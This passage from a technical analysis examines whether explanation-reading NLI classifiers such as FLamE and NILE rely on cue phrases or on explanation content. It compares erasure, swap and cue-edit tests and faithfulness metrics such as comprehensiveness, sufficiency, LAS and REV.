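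## Telling reliance on cue phrases from disregard of explanations

Zhou and colleagues concluded from FLamE's low flip rates that the classifier relies on cue phrases, but a classifier that ignored its explanations would also have low flip rates.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A classifier might disregard its explanations, use only the cue phrases, or use only the content. The table gives the expected flip rate in each case. A "cue edit" removes the cue phrase or replaces it with another label's.

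| Hypothesis | Erasing the explanations | Same-label swap | Noun/verb replacement | Cue edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards explanations | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Uses the cue phrase | High | Low | Low | High |
| Uses the content | High | High | High | Low |

"Low" need not mean zero, because the edits are imperfect. For example, a swap sometimes brings in an explanation without the right cue phrase, and a cue edit can change the claim.

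The swap and noun/verb replacement should each give the same results whether a classifier disregards explanations or relies on cue phrases, so no number of these edits can distinguish the two. Erasure can, but it can't distinguish cue reliance from use of content. A tester therefore needs at least two kinds of edit, and erasure plus a swap would be enough in principle.

### Same swap result, different classifiers

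Kumar and Talukdar ran both tests on NILE with SNLI's development set. They tested versions trained with and without the extra examples that pair items with the wrong explanations. The figures are accuracies.

| Version | Extra examples | Unedited | After the swap | Explanations erased | Item erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | No | 91.7% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 72.9% |
| Independent | No | 91.6% | 88.1% | 33.8% | 69.4% |
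| Aggregate | No | 91.6% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% |
| Independent | Yes | 91.3% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% |
| Aggregate | Yes | 91.2% | 31.6% | 33.8% | 40.7% |

Without the extra examples, Append and Independent score almost the same after the swap, at 88.5% and 88.1%, but erasing the explanations affects them very differently. Append loses only half a point, so it hardly needs explanations. Independent falls to chance because its three label scores tie without explanations. It needs three explanations that it can distinguish, but they can be about other items.

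Append is therefore close to the disregard row of the table, and Independent is close to the cue row. Independent might instead be using another feature that survives a swap, such as sentence structure. Kumar and Talukdar write only that it "presumably uses the form of the explanation". A cue edit would show how much Independent relies on the cue phrase.

Append doesn't completely disregard its explanations. It loses 3.2 points when they come from other items and 0.5 points when they are missing.

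These are accuracies, and flip rates could be higher than the drop in accuracy. Independent was right on 91.6% of items before the swap and 88.1% after it, so at least 3.5% of its predictions flipped. It was right both times on at least 79.7% of items, and those predictions can't have flipped, so the flip rate is at most 20.3%.

With the extra examples, Independent's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3% after the swap, so at least 56% of its predictions changed, which rules out reliance on the cue phrase alone. The drop is also roughly what the training should produce, since the extra examples taught the classifier to give low scores to explanations from other items.

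But the classifier may have learned only to check whether the explanation and the item share words. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness in a similar test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced an item's premise with one from a different item and counted how often an inference model's prediction of entailment or contradiction changed. The prediction should change because two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral. They warn that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly, because unrelated sentences share few words. Similarly, an explanation about puppies is easy for NILE's classifier to reject when the item is about a truck. A harder test would use a bad explanation made of the item's own words, such as "A truck is a type of man."

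Random pairs in SNLI are also more related than they seem. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of them, the neutral label was correct for only 70%, partly because so many captions mention a man, a woman or some people. They left SNLI out of their study for this reason. An explanation swapped in from another SNLI item may also fit its new item by accident, so the swap may not remove all relevant content.

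### Why comprehensiveness and sufficiency misled

Kumar and Talukdar based their erasure test on two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select words from their input as an explanation. If x is the full input, r the selected words and p the probability of the label that the model predicts for x, then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

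sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90. The probability drops to 0.30 without the selected words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and a high value is good because it means the words mattered to the prediction. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and a low value is good because it means the words are nearly enough by themselves.

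For NILE, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be computed from accuracy instead of probability. Without the extra examples, Independent has a comprehensiveness of 57.8 points and a sufficiency of 22.2, compared with 57.5 and 45.2 with them. By these measures, the version without the extra examples seems more faithful, even though, unlike the other version, it is hardly affected when its explanations are about something else.

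Comprehensiveness is uninformative here because the architecture guarantees it. All four Independent and Aggregate classifiers scored 33.8% without explanations, which suggests that each predicted the same label for every item.

The measure is more useful in its original setting, where it can compare the effects of removing different words. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues removed the words that mattered most according to LIME, which ranks words by running the model on many altered copies of the input. The probability dropped by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for random words. NILE's test has no such comparison because it always removes the whole explanation.

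Sufficiency misleads for a different reason. It measures what a classifier can do with explanations alone, not how much it depends on them when it can also read the item. The difference is clearest for Append, which gets 72.9% of items right from the explanations alone. When Append can also read the item, only half a percentage point of its accuracy depends on the explanations.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, also found that a model could take a shortcut but mostly didn't. RoBERTa reached 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, so a model that also gets the premise could largely ignore it. To test this, they chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote 300 premises so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model given both premise and hypothesis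 got about 73% of the rewritten items right, so it was mostly using the premise. It did much worse on items that changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right.

Sufficiency also penalizes NILE for behaving as its designers intended. The extra examples train the classifier to judge whether an explanation suits the item. A classifier that has learned this should do badly without the item, and NILE's accuracy does drop to 46.1%.

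In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even where the measures were meant to apply. They argue that choosing between such measures therefore requires a justification based on what the explanation is supposed to show about the model.

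Erased inputs are also out of distribution, which is why Elazar and colleagues reject erasure as a test of reliance. This objection is weaker when accuracy stays high, because unfamiliar input would normally lower it. Append's 91.2% accuracy is therefore good evidence that it can classify without explanations.

### FLamE's results against the table

Zhou and colleagues used only the swap and noun/verb replacement, the two edits for which disregard and cue reliance predict the same flip rates. They did not compare their results with what each hypothesis predicts. The rest of this section uses their numbers and printed outputs, but the analysis is not theirs.

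On e-SNLI, the edits changed few predictions but about half of the generating labels. A classifier that almost completely ignores its explanations could produce this pattern, as the first truck matrix showed.

The results fit less well with the idea that the classifier relies only on cue phrases. Replacing nouns and verbs leaves most cue phrases in place, so such a classifier should give nearly the same scores and therefore the same generating label. But the generating label changed for 45.2% of items, so some of the replaced words must have affected the scores, though perhaps only slightly.

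The e-HANS results fit reliance on cue phrases better than disregard of explanations. The swap flipped 11.5% of predictions, which would not have happened if the classifier disregarded its explanations. Replacement flipped none, although it would have flipped some if the classifier relied on the nouns. The classifier could instead have relied on the past-tense verbs, which replacement keeps.

The error analysis also points to the phrase, as the e-HANS figures for its four groups of items show.

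| Which classifier was right | Share of e-HANS items | Davinci generated "not know" correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.7% | 88.6% |
| Only FLamE | 5.2% | 100% |
| Only the classifier without explanations | 4.0% | 15% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 66.4% |

The percentages in the error analysis all fit a test set of 1,000 items. If so, FLamE alone was right on 52 items and the other classifier alone on 40. The 95% Wilson intervals for the phrase's frequency in these two groups are then 93–100% and 7–29%, so the difference is much too large to be due to the choice of test items. The 52 items include both labels (53.8% are entailment), so FLamE was not just predicting one label more often.

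The ten e-HANS items that Zhou and colleagues print from these two groups show the same pattern. In eight of them, either both of Davinci's explanations contain "not know" or neither does. FLamE predicted neutral for the two items where both contain it and entailment for the six where neither does, although neutral was the correct label for four of those six.

In one of the four, the premise is that the artisans thanked the writer and the worker, and the hypothesis is that the writer thanked the worker. The entailment explanation was "the artisans are part of the worker", which doesn't support any label. FLamE predicted entailment anyway, as it would if it were responding to the absence of "not know". But there are only ten items, all from groups where the two classifiers disagreed, so they can't show how often FLamE follows the phrase.

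A correct cue phrase doesn't always lead to a correct label. If the 66.4% covers every item in its group, about 16% of all test items had the right phrase from Davinci but the wrong label from both classifiers. An item's other explanation may have contained a conflicting cue. FLamE's scores also include those of a classifier that reads no explanations, and that classifier may have pulled the result towards the wrong label.

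### Comparing FLamE with a classifier that reads no explanations

FLamE has no erasure result, but as a rough substitute, the error analysis can be used to estimate how often FLamE and the no-explanation classifier predict different labels. On e-HANS, which has two labels, exactly one of them was right for 9.2% of items (5.2% + 4.0%). This is the full disagreement rate, because with two labels they must agree whenever both are wrong. On e-SNLI, exactly one was right for 12.2% of items, and both were wrong for another 12.6%. They may have chosen different wrong labels, so the disagreement rate is between 12.2% and 24.8%.

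| Dataset | Disagreement with the no-explanation classifier | Flips after the swap | Flips after noun/verb replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 12.2–24.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| e-HANS | 9.2% | 11.5% | 0% |

On e-SNLI, FLamE and the no-explanation classifier must have disagreed on at least 12.2% of items, which is higher than both flip rates. Replacement changed 4.5% of FLamE's predictions, so the two must still have disagreed on at least 12.2% − 4.5% = 7.7% of items afterwards. On e-HANS, they still disagreed on the full 9.2%. If the explanations caused these disagreements, much of their effect remained after most nouns were replaced, as expected if FLamE relies on cue phrases.

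But the explanations may not have caused them, because the two classifiers came from separate training runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang found that pairs of RoBERTa-large runs with different random seeds agreed on 98% of items in a film-review task but only 68% in COPA, a two-choice test of cause and effect. Agreement tended to be lower with less training data, and FLamE used only 16 training examples per label.

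Models can diverge especially widely on HANS, the source of e-HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS items that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66.2%. FLamE's classifier trained on e-HANS itself, but its 32 training items can include at most 32 of the 118 patterns. Differences in training alone could easily produce a disagreement of 9.2%.

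If the two classifiers differed only by chance, each should be right about equally often when they disagree. On e-HANS the split was 52 to 40, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. On e-SNLI it was 91 to 31, which is very unlikely to be chance. FLamE may still have had a lucky training run, and part of its advantage may come from combining it with a no-explanation classifier. Zhou and colleagues found that this combination improved performance across their settings.

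On e-HANS, the phrase "not know" still provides the stronger evidence that the classifier does not disregard explanations. FLamE does better on exactly the items where Davinci used the phrase correctly, and random differences between training runs would not be expected to produce that pattern.

Combining the classifiers also makes flips rarer. Suppose that after an edit, the explanation-reading classifier scores neutral 1.0 higher than entailment, while the no-explanation classifier scores entailment 1.5 higher than neutral. Their average favours entailment by 0.25, so FLamE's prediction stays the same even though the explanation-reading classifier's prediction has changed. The low flip rates may therefore understate how much the explanations affect that classifier.

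### The smallest design that would decide

A tester could settle the question with five versions of each item's explanations. Four come from crossing two choices, whether to keep or change the cue phrase and whether to keep or change the content. The fifth has no explanations. For the neutral explanation of the truck item, the four could be:

| | Content kept | Content changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | A man can lean over a truck without resting on it, so we do not know whether he is touching it. | A dog can run past a stick without wanting it, so we do not know whether it is playing. |
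| Cue changed | A man can lean over a truck without resting on it, which implies that he is touching it. | A dog can run past a stick without wanting it, which implies that it is playing. |

Changing both at once matters because the cue and the content may be backups for each other. A classifier might use whichever is available, and then changing only one would flip few predictions. FLamE's low flip rates on e-SNLI would fit this too. The expected flip rates, compared with the original explanations, are:

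| Version | Disregards explanations | Uses the cue | Uses the content | Uses either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the content changed | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Only the cue changed | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Both changed | Low | High | High | High |
| Explanations erased | Low | High | High | High |

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used much the same design on worked examples in a prompt. The study separated the numbers in each example from the surrounding wording and made one or both irrelevant to the question. On 800 arithmetic problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 48.5% correctly with normal examples, 27.5% with irrelevant numbers, 32.8% with irrelevant wording and 11.0% with both. With no reasoning in the examples, it answered 15.4% correctly. The two separate losses add up to 36.7 points, close to the 37.5 lost when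 both parts were irrelevant, so in this case neither part made up for the loss of the other.

How to change the cues depends on how the classifier scores explanations. For NILE's Independent version, the tester could rotate the cues so that each explanation gets another label's cue. The truck item's contradiction explanation, for example, would get "implies", the entailment cue. A classifier that identified explanations by their cues would treat this explanation as the one for entailment. Since entailment fits the item, the explanation would get the highest score, and the classifier would predict contradiction. Across the test set, accuracy would fall far below a third.

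The same rotation would not work for FLamE. If only the cues mattered, the rotation would just reorder the rows of the score matrix. The highest score would stay in the same column, so no predictions would change, although every generating label would. The tester should instead give all of an item's explanations the same cue, taken from a label that the classifier did not originally predict.

The design also needs a check on how many predictions change after any small edit. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) does something similar with language models that judge pairs of summaries, keeping the summaries fixed and changing only their source labels, sometimes to placebo labels. A placebo edit to the truck explanation could replace "A man" with "Someone", which affects neither the cue nor the argument. People would also have to read a sample of the cue edits, because "which implies that he is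 touching it" makes the explanation absurd, and a classifier that uses content might react to that.

For erasure, the tester could retrain the classifier on edited inputs, as Hase and colleagues did, so that it is used to missing explanations. The retraining would add copies of the training items with only the explanation removed. Retraining might change what the classifier relies on, so the tester should run the other four versions on both the original and the retrained classifier. Retraining would be pointless for NILE's Independent version, since its label scores would still tie when the explanations are erased.

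The tester should repeat these tests on several training runs. Kumar and Talukdar trained each version of NILE with five seeds and reported the run with the best development accuracy. For the Independent version without the extra examples, one bad seed lowered the average from 91.4% to 90.2%. A failed run can be spotted by its accuracy, but two runs with the same accuracy could differ in how much they rely on the cue phrase. With FLamE, the tester should also run the edits on the explanation-reading classifier alone, before combining its scores with those of the classifier that never sees an explanation.

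## What the edits show about faithfulness

When a system predicts "neutral" for the truck item and displays the neutral explanation, a reader will probably assume it considered whether someone can lean over a truck without touching it. If people act on the prediction, it matters whether this is true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the forecast. They think this could be the worst case.

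An explanation could misrepresent how the generator produced it or how the classifier used it. Editing the finished text tests only the classifier's use of it, because the edits come after the generator has run.

Under predict-then-explain, the generator wrote a neutral explanation mainly because the prompt asked for one. It also wrote an explanation for contradiction. To find out what else influenced the generator, a tester has to change the item and generate the explanation again. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) studies language models that explain their own answers. It measures which concepts in a question most affect the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them.

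### Causing a prediction without giving the reason

Suppose a classifier reads one explanation per item and has learned that "we do not know" means neutral. Deleting the phrase changes the classifier's prediction, so the explanation was a cause of that prediction. But the explanation's argument about leaning and touching had no effect, so anyone who took it as the reason for the prediction would be wrong.

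There is a precise definition of this problem for explanations that highlight part of the input. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a method for explaining diagnoses that highlights the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact is medically relevant, but anyone who knows the rule can read off the diagnosis. They call such explanations *encoding*. Let y be the label, x_v the values of the highlighted inputs, and E_v an indicator that is 1 when the method chooses to highlight those inputs. The explanation is encoding if, for some values a that occur with nonzero probability,

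P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In other words, the method's choice of what to highlight carries information about the label that the highlighted values don't.

One example uses three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. The method highlights a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who sees only that a is 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because c might be 0. Someone who also knows that the method chose to highlight a can infer that c is 1, even though the explanation never shows c, and should raise the probability to 0.9.

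Existing tests can miss this. One of them, ROAR, removes the highlighted inputs and checks how well the remaining ones predict the label. Here they are useless, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), instead takes the average log probability of the correct label given only the highlighted values, ignoring the method's choice. In the coin example, the scores are:

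| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|
| Always c | −0.69 |
| Always a | −0.61 |
| a or b, depending on c (encoding) | −0.44 |
| All three coins | −0.33 |

An explanation that shows everything gets the best score, and it isn't encoding. But if the explanation can show only one coin, the encoding method scores highest. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness by building explanations from words statistically associated with whatever label a model had predicted. On film reviews, ten such words were enough to reach an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them as encoding.

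Free-text explanations don't highlight inputs, so the definition applies only by analogy. An explanation's content corresponds to the highlighted values, and its cue phrase corresponds to the choice of what to highlight. An explanation encodes the label if its phrasing makes the label easier to predict than it would be from the content alone.

Encoding can also arise when a system chooses which explanation to display. Kumar and Talukdar built a version of NILE in which the classifier reads only the premise and hypothesis, so the explanations cannot influence its predictions. The system then displays the ready-made explanation for the predicted label. Five annotators judged an average of 81.4 of its first 100 explanations correct, compared with 80.8 for the Independent version without extra training examples and 82.4 for the one with them. The same-label swap had sharply reduced accuracy only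 for the version with the extra examples, a difference that people could not have seen by reading only the explanations.

### Does the generator decide first?

Kumar and Talukdar's argument against explain-then-predict raises a related problem. If the generator must infer the label before it can explain it, and the classifier relies only on the explanation's form, then the generator in effect predicts the label and then justifies it, much like a predict-then-explain system.

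The argument is more convincing about the classifier than about the generator. A language model writes one word at a time, and the cue phrase may come late. In the truck item's neutral explanation, the justification comes before "we do not know", so the generator could have settled on neutral while writing the justification. It has no such opportunity when the explanation begins with "Just because". A tester could stop the generator just before the cue phrase, edit the justification and let the generator continue. If it wrote the same phrase after many different justifications, it had probably settled on the label in advance. Even then, the justification might be accurate, since a person can decide first and still give the real reason afterwards.

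As support, Kumar and Talukdar cite *Make Up Your Mind!*, in which Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested whether an explain-then-predict model would write explanations that contradict each other. The model's classifier reads only the explanation. For each explanation the model wrote, the researchers made contradictory versions by deleting a "not" or switching templates. They trained a second model to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, and used it to write a new hypothesis for each contradictory version. They then gave the original premise and the new hypothesis to the first model and checked whether it produced one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

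In one case, the premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct, from 9,824 test items. In a hand-checked sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, so an estimated 443 pairs, or 4.5% of the test set, were genuine. A search that didn't require word-for-word matches would probably have found more. However, Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

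They point out that a contradictory pair doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, since the model may have processed the fact correctly for one hypothesis and incorrectly for the other. The false sentence about snowboarding could have come from a generator that chose contradiction first and then filled in a template, or from one that got the fact wrong. And because that sentence was the classifier's only input, it did cause the wrong label. The contradictions therefore fit Kumar and Talukdar's argument but are not strong evidence for it.

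### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Another way to assess explanations is to measure how much they help an observer predict the model's output, a property called *simulatability*. An explanation that reveals the label helps for a trivial reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their observer, or *simulator*, is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They trained it to predict another model's outputs from the item and the explanation, randomly hiding one or the other so that it learned to use each alone.

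Let s be 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's output and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator is right when it reads only the explanation. With n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking explanations, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [ s(item, explanation) − s(item) ], over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [ s(item, explanation) − s(item) ], over non-leaking explanations

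LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Group | Items | Right with the explanation | Right without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 89 | 80 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 4 | 6 | −20 points |

Over all 100 items, the explanations raised the simulator's accuracy from 86% to 93%. But the LAS is −5 points, because it weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally and the non-leaking explanations misled the simulator.

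Equal weighting causes trouble when nearly everything leaks. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. At 97%, half the score for the SNLI test set depends on roughly 300 of its 9,824 items. If every explanation leaked, LAS₀ would require dividing by zero. The scores on SNLI are already unstable, as a comparison of two simulators shows (in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals):

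| Explanations | T5-Base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | −1.09 ± 2.69 |
| Generated, one per item | 0.55 ± 0.87 | −0.44 ± 0.95 |
| Generated, one per label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 4.74 ± 9.68 |

For the human explanations, only the simulator changed, and the score went from clearly positive to slightly negative. (For the generated ones, Hase and colleagues changed the task model as well.)

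The leakage measure also doesn't distinguish cue phrases from content. Both "A girl is not a boy" and "You can not infer they are at church" count as leaking, although only the first gives a reason. And with three equally common labels, a third of all explanations would count as leaking even if the simulator guessed at random.

### Is leakage a fault?

Hase and colleagues write that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad and that the explanation's content is what matters. This is right as a point about writing, since it would be hard to explain that a girl is not a boy without revealing that the label is contradiction. Crowd workers also seemed to prefer leaking explanations. On SNLI, they rated them 3.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.02 for the others, and leakage predicted ratings better than the simulator's accuracy did when it was given both the item and the explanation. But the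 workers may have been responding to the stock phrases too.

If LAS measures content, explanations without any should score badly, but several don't. "You can not infer they are at church" only restates that the label is neutral, but it received the highest possible score for a single item from both T5 and a human simulator. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) reports a LAS of 0.068 for explanations generated from the label alone, higher than the 0.047 for explanations generated from the whole item and the label.

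Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, found the same weakness with sentences that merely combine an item with its label, such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." On a set of commonsense questions, such sentences scored quite high on LAS. Their alternative measures what an explanation adds to the restatement:

REV = log p(label | explanation, restatement) − log p(label | restatement)

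If the explanation raises the label's probability from 0.80 to 0.90, REV is log(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12. For inference items, Chen and colleagues first wrote the restatements from templates such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]". They then had to paraphrase the restatements so that the evaluating models wouldn't learn the templates, which means cue phrases were a problem for REV too.

So Hase and colleagues' reply is correct about explanations as texts, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations are faithful. High leakage means a classifier could predict the label from the phrasing alone. Finding out whether a particular classifier does so requires editing the explanations it reads.

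### Sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient

If replacing an explanation's content never changes a classifier's prediction, that content is unlikely to have been the reason for the prediction, unless something else, such as another label's explanation, supports the same prediction. But a changed prediction doesn't prove that the classifier followed the argument. NILE with the extra training examples, for instance, may only be checking for shared words. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar asymmetry in many tests of faithfulness, where one counterexample can show that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful might require checking every possible input.

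Sia and colleagues test whether the classifier's predictions are consistent with the logic of the explanation. They use the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis, then check the new prediction. If "The dog is barking at the girl" is an entailment and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, then "The animal is barking at the girl" should be an entailment too. If the label is contradiction because A is not B, replacing A with B in the hypothesis should turn it into an entailment. The classifier they tested isn't given the explanation, so a cue phrase can't affect the result. Their score also ranked explanations generated from the label alone below those generated from the full input (−0.245 against 0.126), while LAS did not.

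This is a better test of reasoning than a flip rate, but it can be wrong in both directions. It can count an unfaithful explanation as faithful, because almost any competent classifier would accept that the animal is barking, whatever its reason for accepting that the dog was. It can also count a good explanation as unfaithful. One SNLI premise describes a girl running and leaning over an object, with the hypothesis "A boy runs into a wall". "A girl is not a boy" is a good reason for contradiction, but changing the hypothesis to "A girl runs into a wall" does not make it an entailment, because the premise mentions no wall. Sia and colleagues assume that each explanation is sufficient for its label. This one isn't, so the test would wrongly count it as unfaithful.

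A tester could adapt the idea to a classifier that reads one explanation per item by keeping the truck item's neutral explanation but changing the hypothesis to "A man is leaning over a truck". The premise would then entail the hypothesis, and the explanation's argument contains no reason to think otherwise. If the classifier predicts entailment without the explanation and neutral with it, it is probably relying on the phrase "we do not know".

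Jacovi and Goldberg would accept less than perfect faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model's process, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input, and to judge whether that is enough for the intended use. Flip rates suit this approach if testers report them separately for different groups of items.

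Another suggestion is to judge explanations only by whether they help people predict what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict another model's answers to altered yes/no questions, with and without its explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger one, though the gain depended heavily on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. Justifications written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it.

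Useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system, although the highlighting never reflects its reasoning. A cue phrase can likewise be useful without reflecting the classifier's reasoning.

### Testing the tests

Researchers rarely know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they can't easily check whether a faithfulness test works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) got around this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing facts in models. In their example, one copy of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both should say that Paris is not the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and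 unfaithful to the second. They counted how often each of seven measures scored the faithful explanation in such a pair higher. Random scoring would get 0.5.

No measure was significantly better than 0.5 on all four tasks with both models tested. Paraphrasing the reasoning was the most reliable measure, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. Replacing the reasoning with filler scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 but only 0.280 with Gemma 2. Simulatability never exceeded 0.077. The edits may have caused some of these failures, as they seemed unreliable for one task.

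A measure can score near zero, which is worse than random, without consistently rating unfaithful explanations higher, because a tie counts as a failure. Simulatability often gives both explanations the same score, and so does the filler test if it records only whether the answer changed. With Qwen on fact-checking, that version of the filler test scored 0.008, while the version that measures the change in the answer's probability scored 0.824. This is another reason to report changes in probability alongside flip rates.

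Explanation-reading classifiers are easier to check in this way because a tester can build one whose reasons are known. The tester could train one classifier on explanations with randomly chosen content words and hide the items, so that it could learn little except the template, and train another on explanations without their cue phrases. The same-label swap and the cue edit should give clearly different results for the two classifiers. If they didn't, FLamE's low flip rates would be weak evidence about what it relies on.

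## Training classifiers to use what explanations say

There are several ways to train a classifier to use the content of explanations, including adding examples like those that made NILE sensitive to swapped explanations. All of them alter explanations or items during training, but a classifier can often handle the altered examples with a new shortcut.

### Explanations from other items

NILE's classifier could do well by recognising which label an explanation argues for and then judging the item directly. Kumar and Talukdar added training examples where this fails. For each item, they took explanations in the correct label's form from other items, and trained the classifier to score the item's own explanation higher. For the truck item, the classifier would have to score "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" above explanations such as "Sisters are women".

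Suppose training uses softmax to compare one genuine explanation with two borrowed ones, all of which support entailment. A classifier that uses only the explanation's type gives all three the same score, so each gets a probability of one third and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. The loss can fall below this only if the classifier uses something that differs between explanations of the same type.

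On the SNLI test set, this lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 90.7% for Independent and from 91.1% to 90.9% for Aggregate. Both drops are about the size of the standard deviation between training runs. Accuracy fell more on MNLI, from 74.8% to 72.9% for Independent and from 75.7% to 72.9% for Aggregate. This may be because the generators, which were trained only on SNLI, write worse explanations for MNLI, and a classifier that depends more on explanations loses more accuracy when they are bad. Annotators judged about 82 of Independent's first 100 explanations correct on SNLI but only 46 on MNLI.

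Kumar and Talukdar warn that the classifier could still learn other shortcuts. It could reject the borrowed explanations just by checking whether they share words with the item. The item's own explanations for wrong labels do share its words, but the classifier could reject those because their form doesn't fit the label it would predict anyway. For example, it could reject "A propeller is a type of ball" just because the item isn't an entailment. It wouldn't have to judge whether an explanation is true unless training also included false explanations with the right form and the item's own words.

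### Lower confidence when the explanation is damaged

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to be less confident when its explanations are missing or damaged. Their generator, the 20-billion-parameter language model GPT-NeoX, writes an explanation for each answer choice after seeing seven examples. The classifier, T5-Base, reads the question, the choices and one explanation at a time. It scores each choice by the average log probability of its words. As in FLamE, the scores can differ even if the classifier ignores the explanations.

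Training therefore includes damaged explanations. In about half the batches, the classifier can't read the explanations at all, because the researchers mask them. In the rest, random tokens (words or parts of words) replace 30% of each explanation. The target for these examples comes from *label smoothing*, which moves some of the probability from the correct answer to all the choices equally:

Q′(a) = (1 − ε) Q(a) + ε/n

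Here Q(a) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, n is the number of choices, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With five choices and an ε of 0.5, the target is 60% for the correct answer and 10% for each of the others. If R stands for the original explanations and R′ for the damaged ones, the full loss is:

L = − Σ Q(a) log P(a | question, R) − Σ Q′(a) log P(a | question, R′)

Both sums run over the answer choices. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets. Each question has five choices in CommonsenseQA, two (yes and no) in StrategyQA, four in OpenBookQA and eight in QASC. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

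| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 58.7 / – | 58.1 / – | 55.9 / – | 35.6 / – |
| Ordinary training with explanations | 59.5 / 18.8 | 57.1 / 1.5 | 56.7 / 17.0 | 37.5 / 37.9 |
| Masking only | 60.5 / 17.4 | 59.1 / 1.7 | 58.4 / 13.1 | 37.4 / 34.1 |
| Replacement only | 60.4 / 22.5 | 58.7 / 2.1 | 58.1 / 18.0 | 37.5 / 34.6 |
| PINTO (both) | 61.7 / 24.2 | 60.9 / 3.4 | 58.9 / 18.0 | 37.8 / 39.0 |

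PINTO was more accurate than ordinary training on every dataset, though only barely on QASC. It also did better when Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. After training on CommonsenseQA, for example, it got 34.9% right on OpenBookQA, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training. Masking alone lowered LAS on three of the four datasets, so most of the improvement in LAS seems to come from replacement or from combining it with masking.

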